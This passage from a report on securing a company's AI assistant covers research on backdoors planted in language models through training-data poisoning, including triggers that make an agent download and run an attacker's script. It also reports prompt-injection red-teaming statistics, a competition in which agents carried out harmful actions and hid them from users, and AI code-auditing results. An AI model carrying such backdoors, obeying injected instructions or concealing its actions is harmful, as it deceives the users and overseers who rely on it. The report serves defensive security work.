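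*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

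The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the resulting text, meaning how improbable it was. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. One hundred documents were too few at any model size.

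Fine-tuning followed the same pattern, which matters more to the company with the staff assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The company therefore should not rely on a large number of honest help-desk records to offset an insider's invented ones.

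Gibberish is only a nuisance, however, and is much simpler to teach a model than leaking a file. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In its own account, Anthropic says that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers' main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set. The experimenters avoided this by inserting the documents themselves.

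A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning survives later training and whether it can cause a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to train models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that runs commands. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as a success if at least one attempt issued a command to download and run an attacker's script.

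| Trigger, for the largest model | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| A folder path containing a company's name | 92.7% |
| A rare string of symbols in pasted text | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks. A company that tested only for capability would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

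The 0.1 percent in this experiment came to roughly 500,000 documents, so combining these success rates with the figure of 250 documents would be misleading. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents in a single run with the rare string, the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of requests.

Poisoning also gives the attacker weaker secrecy than the loan firm has. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who pair trigger inputs with a chosen response in the training data. The model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger through training, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same procedure. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The proof may not cover every document that Hu and colleagues used, since some did not take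 the form of an input and a response. A company that has just downloaded a model also has no examples of inputs that set off a backdoor, and the weights alone do not supply them.

Some scanners are meant to work without such examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research towards such a scanner for models with public weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text from a model and ranks suspicious fragments as possible triggers, but does not work on proprietary models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It may miss triggers that depend on context.

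*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which can find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. For a model with a trigger built on the word "deployment", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor.

### From the audited code to the running system

In ordinary software, too, the program that runs can differ from the source code that auditors read. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic demonstration in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). It concerns the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the machine can execute.

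1. Thompson altered the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this. So he made the compiler recognise its own source as well, and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the result and restored the original source.

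From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler was clean, yet every compiler built from that clean source still planted the password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run code they cannot trust. Programmers can partly address this by rebuilding the compiler with a second, unrelated one and comparing the results.

In December 2024, attackers published versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, that contained a cryptocurrency miner. They had got in through the automated build process, so the miner was absent from the project's public source code. An audit of that code alone would have missed it, which is a good reason to audit the build scripts too.

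The installed dependencies may differ from the versions that auditors read. Configuration can also make sound code insecure, as it did when a careless proxy setup let strangers into OpenClaw.

The model file is the hardest part to check. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the server is loading the file the company approved, and a signature can show who published it, but neither shows how the publisher trained it. Choudhary and colleagues point out that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and that users must judge it from the delivered weights alone. Rebuilding the model for comparison, as with a suspect compiler, would require the original data, the exact training set-up and a lot of computing power.

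Goldwasser and colleagues considered having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed program correctly. Such a proof would take considerably more work than the training itself, and somebody would also have to guarantee that the random numbers were really random. The proof would not help much when the customer relies on the trainer's expertise to decide how to train the model.

### What remains for the code audit

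Booth and colleagues advise organisations to apply secure development practices fully to the parts of a system that allow it, to go as far as possible with the rest, and to document what remains uncovered. They also want secure storage to protect weights and data pipelines as well as code. The record for the staff assistant could look like this.

| Route of attack | What a code audit can check | What to record as uncovered |
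|---|---|---|
| False answers in the help-desk records | Who can add or change records, and whether the code logs it | Whether each answer is honest |
| A replaced model file | Whether the server verifies the fingerprint before loading | How the producer trained the original |
| A compromised build | Build scripts and fixed dependency versions | The compiler and the build service |
| A backdoor in the weights | Which actions the application permits | Whether the backdoor exists |

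An auditor can still do useful work against poisoning. If attackers struggle most to get their text into the training set, the code that collects, filters and stores the data deserves close reading. An auditor can find code that fetches data without verifying it, and a developer can fix it. The company can do this for its fine-tuning records, but not for the text on which the outside producer trained the original model.

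The application code can also limit the harm from an undiscovered backdoor in the model. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run than to guarantee clean data, and suggest isolation, minimal permissions and human confirmation for risky commands. An auditor can verify all of these in the code. If the email tool requires an employee's confirmation before sending anything outside the company, that requirement also covers messages requested by a backdoored model. The model could still give an employee a fraudster's account number in an ordinary answer, which only a test of its behaviour might reveal.

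## Which security tests should be run regularly?

A source-code audit covers one version of the code, but the staff assistant keeps changing. Developers release new application code, the company switches to a newer model, and somebody rewrites the system prompt. Outsiders also discover vulnerabilities in software the company hasn't changed. It therefore makes sense to repeat each test after the kind of change that could make its last result out of date.

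| When | Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Unit tests for security requirements | Code that no longer meets a requirement | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| Every code change | Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns | Faults that depend on what the code is for |
| Every code change, and daily | Dependency scanning | Outside packages with published vulnerabilities | Unpublished vulnerabilities, copied code |
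| Every code change | Secret scanning | Passwords and keys left in files | Secrets that look like ordinary text |
| Continuously | Fuzzing of file parsers | Crashes, memory errors, endless loops | Faults that cause no visible failure |
| New model, prompt or tool | Model-file scanning | Program code in the file, unapproved files | Backdoors in the weights |
| New model, prompt or tool | Prompt-injection suite | Known attacks that work | New attacks |
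| New model, prompt or tool | Data-leak suite | Planted records that reach the wrong person | Leaks in other words |
| New model, prompt or tool | Robustness tests | Safeguards that fail on unusual input | Variations nobody thought of |
| Yearly, and after a major change | Penetration test | Weaknesses that an attacker can combine | Anything outside the agreed scope and time |
| Yearly, and after a major change | Red teaming | Harmful behaviour of the system in use | Rare failures, later changes |

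### Every code change

A unit test runs one small piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. An example is the test that replaces the model with a stub that always requests an outside email. It takes seconds and gives the same result on every run, so a developer who accidentally removes the confirmation step finds out before the change goes live. However, the test uses an imitation of the mail system, and the real one may forward a message in a way that the imitation does not.

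Static analysis is easier to use if it reports only the alerts that a change adds, because developers who face thousands of old alerts tend to ignore the new ones as well.

Dependency scanning checks the versions of the assistant's third-party packages against public lists of known vulnerabilities. It also has to run daily, because a new CVE can be published for a package even when the company's code hasn't changed. The scanner will not recognise vulnerable code that a programmer copied from one project into another, which is how the ShadowMQ flaw spread between inference servers. It can also overlook a copy of llama.cpp inside a larger product.

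Secret scanning looks for text with the format of a known type of key, or for strings that look too random to be words, so it would miss a mail password such as "Summer-in-Lisbon". It should cover earlier versions of the code too, since deleting a key from the latest version leaves it in the project's history. For an AI system, the company should also scan the system prompt and the fine-tuning records, because employees sometimes paste passwords into help-desk tickets and a model can memorise them. Once a key has leaked, the company has to replace it.

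### Continuous fuzzing

Fuzzing has no natural end, so it suits a machine that runs all the time. For the assistant, the best targets are the program that extracts text from CVs and the one that loads models, because both read files from strangers. If the inference server's maintainers already fuzz it, the company can leave that to them and focus on code that nobody else tests.

A fuzzer detects a failure only if the program crashes, hangs or breaks a rule that the testers have specified. If the CV reader correctly extracts a hidden instruction and passes it to the model, the fuzzer reports no failure.

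### Every new model, prompt or tool

Model-file scanning checks that a new file has the permitted format, has an approved fingerprint and contains no program code. It takes little time but does not test how the model behaves.

To test behaviour, the company needs a copy of the assistant with invented documents. A prompt-injection suite contains CVs, emails and web pages with planted instructions, each paired with an event that must not happen, such as a message to an outside address. In a data-leak suite, the tester puts a unique invented salary into each restricted file, asks questions from accounts without access to those files, and searches the answers, prompts and outgoing traffic for the salaries. A simple search misses the leak if the model rounds a planted salary of 61,437 to "a little over sixty thousand", so a person should also read a sample of the answers.

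Robustness tests vary the input in less hostile ways, for example with spelling mistakes, very long documents, a tool that returns an error, or another language. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that most testing processes cover only English. A company with offices in Lisbon and Vienna should run its suites in Portuguese and German too.

Even a small change to the system prompt is reason to repeat all the behavioural tests, because nobody can reliably predict its side effects from the wording. The tests should also run on a regular schedule when nobody has changed anything, because new documents keep entering the document store and a provider may update a rented model without being asked. Majumdar and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for such drift in behaviour.

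### Yearly, and after a major change

A penetration test can find faults that the narrower tests don't cover, especially careless configuration. Penetration testers look for faults like the exposed control interface on Gradio's server and the proxy setups that opened OpenClaw to strangers. The yearly interval is a matter of judgement. A change is major if it gives the assistant a new power, a new group of users or a new source of untrusted text, so adding a tool that deletes files would be enough to justify a test.

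Red teaming is broader, and Majumdar and colleagues want it to begin before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the task needs AI at all and what the system must never do. They also want legal, policy and subject experts on the team. In the assistant's case, someone from human resources may know that recruiters confirm forty messages in a row on a Friday afternoon, while a security specialist may not. The proposal covers much more than security, so following all of it will take a larger budget than a security team usually has.

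Red teaming has no agreed standard. Majumdar and colleagues say that the field lacks consensus on scope, structure and criteria. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier AI red teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities. This ranking should be treated with some caution, because the security firm Irregular, which sells red teaming, helped design the research and employs three of the paper's authors. Until a standard exists, a red-teaming contract should state which version of the system the testers attack, what access they have, and how many attempts they make.

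### When the model passes and the system fails

Majumdar and colleagues mainly criticise AI red teaming for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the systems that contain them. They separate *micro-level* red teaming, which tests the model, from *macro-level* red teaming, which covers the whole system from first idea to retirement.

Suppose the company wants to give the assistant a new model. A tester sends the model 500 CVs with hidden instructions, and it follows none of them, so the company releases it. The next day an employee asks the assistant what her colleague earns. The application still searches with an administrator's rights, so it puts the salary review into the prompt. Without any attack, the model summarises the review accurately, as its developers intended.

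The application might also send requests to the old model whenever the new one is busy. The company then learns nothing about those requests from the 500 CVs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to hijack the system during coding tasks. The system has a filter that checks requests for cybersecurity content and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test, the filter passed on about 64 percent of requests. Attacks succeeded only through the older model, with none succeeding in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

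Testing only Fable 5.1's own answers would have given a perfect score, but 57 percent of attempts on the full arrangement succeeded. The perfect score also overstates what is known about Fable 5.1, because the filter decided which requests the model received, and nobody knows how it would have handled the rest. The filter is meant to prevent misuse, but here it increased a different risk by passing work to a weaker model.

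A system can also pass when its model fails, as in the stub test, so a company needs both results. The model test estimates how often the surrounding safeguards will be needed, and the system test checks that they work. Majumdar and colleagues recommend sharing findings between the two kinds of test. For example, if the company opens the assistant to suppliers, the model's tests should include suppliers' documents.

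### What a hundred failed attacks prove

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a prompt-injection test estimates how often attacks succeed rather than giving a simple pass. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.03. A tester who sees 100 failed attempts can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 3 percent. For other numbers of attempts with no successes, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

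Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

| Test attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance that an attack with this rate works at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
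| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

After 100 clean attempts, then, the company cannot exclude an attack that would almost certainly succeed against it within another 100.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they seldom are in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts at the hard ones achieve little. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate for 100 attempts directly rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

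A clean result is also weaker evidence when the attacks are variations on one another. If a tester rewords one idea 100 times, the result covers only that idea. Repetition can inflate bad results too. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many successful attacks may be repeats of the same one. Grouping the successes by cause and counting the groups is more informative. If a tester runs 200 documents five times each, the report should state both numbers, because the 1,000 runs are not 1,000 different attacks.

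A company can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it, but also that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. An attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time becomes considerably less useful if the company limits how many documents one sender can submit and raises an alarm when the email tool refuses a request.

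### Why a fixed test set flatters the system

The 3 percent bound applies to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker can look for a different kind, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did in 2025 when they broke most of the defences they tested. Fixed tests also become less informative over time, because developers tune their systems until the known attacks fail, and the score improves whether or not the system has become harder to attack in new ways. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too near the top for the tests to be very informative. OpenAI therefore trained a model to search for new attacks.

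Anthropic's 2026 results show how much a test's outcome depends on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts at each scenario.

| Model, with extended reasoning on | Successful attempts, first attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker |
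|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less safe against the second. A buyer who relied on the earlier figures would have picked Opus 5, which did worse in the harder test.

These rates may overstate the risk from outsiders. Gray Swan trained each attacker on the scenarios later used in the test, and Anthropic calls the stronger test a highly permissive threat model. Outsiders usually don't know the details of their target and can't rehearse on it thousands of times. This argument is weaker for a dishonest employee, who can practise on the assistant every day.

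### Recent prompt-injection results

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, including the number of attempts. The figures for Fable 5.1 are below. The added safeguards are filters that scan whatever the agent reads for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a check that can block the agent's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
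|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks in 37 scenarios | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% success | Not part of the test |
| Coding, first attacker | 200 per scenario | 31 of 40 scenarios broken | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 per scenario | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 per scenario | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

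The results against the stronger coding attacker show why the success rate has to be reported together with the number of attempts. The filters cut the share of successful attempts from 57 to 13 percent, but with 200 attempts the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters. The filters therefore helped much more against an attacker who gets one try than against one who gets hundreds.

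The zero result for web browsing is encouraging but limited. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of all such situations, the upper bound would be about 2.7 percent of situations. Testers also developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1.

With 15 attempts, the fixed attacks had a success rate of 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others. Gray Swan ran the comparison, but Anthropic published the figures and left out models that the original attackers had targeted, reasoning that attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest.

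According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks through chat, but on an average of 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, which arrive in tools and outside content. The staff assistant is most exposed to indirect attacks, since they can arrive in CVs. The 3.77 percent figure should not be ranked against the table's figures for Fable 5.1, because OpenAI used different tests. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic tested four kinds of use and showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI tested one kind and gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection results.

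Human attackers succeed too. In a three-week public competition, Gray Swan had 464 people attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Of more than 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3 percent) met both conditions. An employee watching the screen would have noticed nothing wrong in those cases, which is a reason to check logs and outgoing traffic in tests as well as the assistant's answers.

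Newer models have already replaced some of these. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. A new model may score zero partly because the tests are old. The security vendor PromptArmor says that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which imitates long office tasks, is the only one it knows of with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but one would expect the same result if the other benchmarks had become too easy.

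None of these figures describes the staff assistant, which runs a downloaded model that the company fine-tuned itself and lacks the filters that Anthropic or OpenAI add to their products. The company can use published results to choose a base model, but after that it needs its own test results.

### Turning each repair into a permanent test

Fixed faults can come back when a developer restores an old file, rewrites a function without knowing why it contained an odd-looking check, or copies code from a project that never had the fix. A project may even undo a fix on purpose, as Hugging Face did with safetensors. Whoever fixes a vulnerability should therefore add a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and run it with every relevant change. If nobody has seen the test fail on the old version, it may not be testing for the fault.

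The test should cover the cause of the flaw, not just the input that revealed it. For the tensor whose size wrapped to zero, one test file with 65,536 rows and columns is not enough, because a programmer could reject that number and leave the multiplication unchecked. The tests should also include 65,537 and 32,768, which overflow in different ways.

Repairs to a model's behaviour need permanent tests even more, since the next model may not have them. Old attacks remain useful for these tests. Anthropic's testers wrote their browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and without safeguards 29 of 1,100 attempts still worked on the system built around Fable 5.1. The company should keep each CV that succeeded as an attack in the injection suite and run it many times, because an attack that works 5 percent of the time will probably fail on a single run even if nobody has fixed anything.

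Developers who fine-tune the model on the same collection should keep part of it back for testing. Otherwise, the suite will measure only whether the model has learned those particular documents. More training examples may not help, as Zorz reports research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming without follow-up to be just for show. They ask organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. That last check is easy to forget. For example, if developers stop a leak by making the email tool ask for confirmation twice, every security test may pass while employees learn to click through both screens.

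## How well do AI models audit code?

AI models can now carry out most steps of a source-code audit, from choosing where to look to drafting a fix. They find many real vulnerabilities, including kinds that no general static-analysis rule describes. But they report faults that do not exist, tend to overrate severity, and find different things on each run. People still have to check the reports and get the code repaired, and that work has become the bottleneck.

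### From a suspicion to a proof

An AI auditor is a language model that can read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. A surrounding program, the harness, starts one or more copies of the model (agents) and gives each a task. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, discuss a vulnerable sign-in function from a program called PolarLearn. In simplified form, it worked like this:

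```python
def sign_in(email, password):
    user = find_user(email)
    if user is None:
        return "invalid credentials"
    if slow_hash(password, user.salt) != user.password_hash:
        return "invalid credentials"
    return start_session(user)
```

An AI auditor could find and prove the flaw in six steps:

1. Map the code. An agent lists the entry points and ranks functions by how much they matter for security. This one handles passwords, so it ranks high.
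2. Form a hypothesis. The function gives the same reply to an unknown address and a wrong password, presumably so that strangers cannot learn who has an account. The agent asks when this would fail. Hashing takes time, and the function does it only for addresses that exist.
3. Trace or run the code. The agent checks whether any other code evens out the response times, or starts a test copy and measures them.
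4. Build a proof. It writes a script that tries a list of addresses and picks out the ones with slow replies.
5. Try to refute the claim. Another agent receives the claim without the reasoning behind it and looks for a reason why the attack would fail, such as a strict limit on sign-in attempts.
6. Report. The surviving claim goes to a person, with the script and a suggested fix.

Models often report bugs without proof unless instructed to include it. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had agents audit a library that connects programs in Rust, a memory-safe language, to older code in C. With no guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 saved output from a memory-error detector for only three of its 99 findings. The agents looked for memory errors and wrong behaviour without being told to, but found no new cases of incomplete safety documentation until the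 instructions listed this as a goal.

### Project Glasswing and its denominators

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had covered more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. The other figures it gave refer to much smaller groups:

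- Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical in severity.
- Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid (90.6 percent) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4 percent).
- Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14 percent).

Comparing the 75 patches with the 23,019 candidates would be misleading, because maintainers had not yet heard about most of the candidates. Anthropic applied the reviewers' results to all 6,202 and expected nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities, but it did not explain how it chose the 1,752 for review. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the rest will contain more mistakes, and the 90.6 percent will be too high for the full set.

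Newer figures cover vulnerabilities of all severities. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the May counts, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

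By November, reviewers had checked 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them valid (94.2 percent). More than 31,000 had not been through this review.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a vulnerability becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some projects fix faults without announcing it, so the count may be too low. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. The 90-day period has since run out for everything reported in May, so it explains less of the November figure.

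Human validation has also fallen behind, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names it as the bottleneck. To address this, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends AI-written reports without human review to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers hear about faults sooner, but they also have to triage the reports, and their time was already scarce.

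### What VulnCheck and curl found

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings. Before it reveals a finding, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the details so that anyone can later check that they have not changed. In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. The ledger answers part of this complaint, since a fingerprint can show that Anthropic recorded a finding by a certain date, though not that the finding is correct.

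Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 findings marked as fixed and 245 marked as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched. He suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully.

Timing probably explains some of the gap. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a finding's public identifiers are listed only after the disclosure period has ended, whereas the dashboard total can include a patch earlier. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 more fixes in the ledger by November, for a total of 217. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard total rose by 208. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of how fast maintainers are fixing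 vulnerabilities. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and found part of the criticism justified and part of it based on a misreading.

VulnCheck's point about severity is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers might underrate faults in their own code, but the outside reviewers in May also confirmed fewer than two thirds of the model's high ratings. The source code may not show who can reach the faulty part or what people use the program for. A company should therefore not use a model's severity rating alone to decide what to fix first.

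Results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, were less favourable than the 94.2 percent figure. According to Garrity, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false positives, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a vulnerability. VulnCheck reports that curl later declined to treat 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports as vulnerabilities.

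These numbers are small, and nobody had reviewed the scanner's reports before they went out. But the reviewers' and maintainers' figures also measure different things. A reviewer can confirm that a bug is real, while a maintainer also considers whether an attacker can reach it and whether the project promises to defend against that attacker. OpenClaw's maintainers rejected most of their "critical" reports on the same grounds. A report can also describe a real vulnerability but be of no use to the maintainer because it duplicates an earlier one. VulnCheck had counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger by November.

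### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs go faster when the organisation that runs the scan also owns the code. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the product launched. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity, and considered the false-positive rate lower than human testers'.

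Anthropic attributes the difference largely to volunteers and coordinated disclosure. An employee who receives a report knows what the component is for, can change the code the same day, and does not have to negotiate publication with a stranger. Firefox is also open source, so having paid staff who know the code probably matters more than whether the code is public.

These examples lack the totals that make the open-source figures useful. Anthropic does not say how many reports its customers rejected or how many vulnerabilities they left open, so nobody can calculate a fix rate. KIberblick notes that the ledger also leaves out repairs that partners make quietly in their own products.

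The company with the staff assistant can repair its own application code and email tool as soon as it has checked a finding. If the AI auditor finds a flaw in the outside inference server, the company has to wait for the maintainers to fix it or maintain its own patch.

### Tests with known vulnerabilities

Field results cannot show what a model missed, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the code contained. So researchers also test models on code with a known vulnerability and check whether the model finds it and explains it correctly.

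Liu and Böhme did this with their tool, Creed, which covers the hypothesis step. For each function, Creed has a model state what the code does, what the developer seems to have assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable, and when it would fail. They tested Creed on 50 functions with recently published vulnerabilities, in ten programming languages. All the methods below used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

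| Method | Root causes found, out of 50 | Findings to read |
|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 310 |
| Security-expert prompt, with extended reasoning | 34 | 384 |
| Security-expert prompt | 27 | 141 |
| Several agents that debate each finding | 21 | 69 |

Static analysis could not have found many of these. Liu and Böhme judged that 21 of the 50 vulnerabilities do not fit any general pattern, and Creed found 15 of those. In one, a payment system let users cancel other users' payments on the same website because it did not check whose payment it was.

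A person using Creed would read about eight findings for each expected vulnerability. Some of the additional findings are also real. When the researchers checked the first finding for each function, 37 of 50 were real, including 14 vulnerabilities they had not been looking for. Most of the false findings occurred because Creed analyses one function at a time and missed a safeguard elsewhere in the program. Adding the debating agents reduced the number of findings to 2.8 per expected vulnerability, but only 18 of the 50 vulnerabilities remained among the findings.

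Creed had an easier task than a real auditor, because every function it received contained a vulnerability. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) instead started with 35 whole C and C++ projects, each with a known *logic vulnerability*, in which the code runs as written but breaks a rule about who may do or see what. In libvirt, which manages virtual machines, one otherwise correct function let read-only users change a setting because it lacked a check that similar functions had.

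Antaeus first ranks functions by their names and the functions they call. This step cut the number to analyse from 186,859 to 6,112. For each remaining function, it gives the model the related code and a summary of what the program protects and from whom. It then drops findings that apply equally to similar code throughout the project.

| Method, all with Claude Opus 4.7 | Found in at least one of three runs, out of 35 | False positives, average per run |
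|---|---|---|
| Antaeus | 20 | 1,732 |
| Agent with Antaeus's ranking | 13 | 1,060 |
| Each function without context | 9 | 2,009 |
| Agent exploring freely | 5 | 410 |

The project summary clearly helps, since Antaeus found only 11 without it. But Antaeus still produced about 87 false positives for each known vulnerability. At ten minutes each, an engineer would need nearly two working days per vulnerability to dismiss them. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because Armillotta and colleagues counted every finding except the known vulnerability as false.

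AI models raise far fewer false alarms about errors that a test can confirm. In Momeu and Sen's study, an AI judge rated only one of 838 findings false, and a second model and repeated tests supported this result for a sample. A program that reads freed memory is wrong whatever its owner intended, and a detector can catch the error as the program runs. By contrast, whether a read-only user may change a timeout depends on a rule that might not be written down.

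The choice of model also matters. Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* that an agent running open models on a laptop could not replace Bandit, a static analysis tool. However, they graded the agent against Bandit's own output, so any real fault that the agent found and Bandit missed would have counted against the agent. Momeu and Sen also tested an open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With full guidance, it found about as many previously unknown defects as Claude Opus 5.5, at a quarter of the cost per defect.

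### Reading code and solving for inputs

Models miss flaws when they read code, so it makes sense to combine them with other methods. One is *symbolic execution*, in which a tool treats a function's inputs as unknowns, like x in an equation. The tool records the conditions along each path through the code and uses a solver to find input values that would cause a failure.

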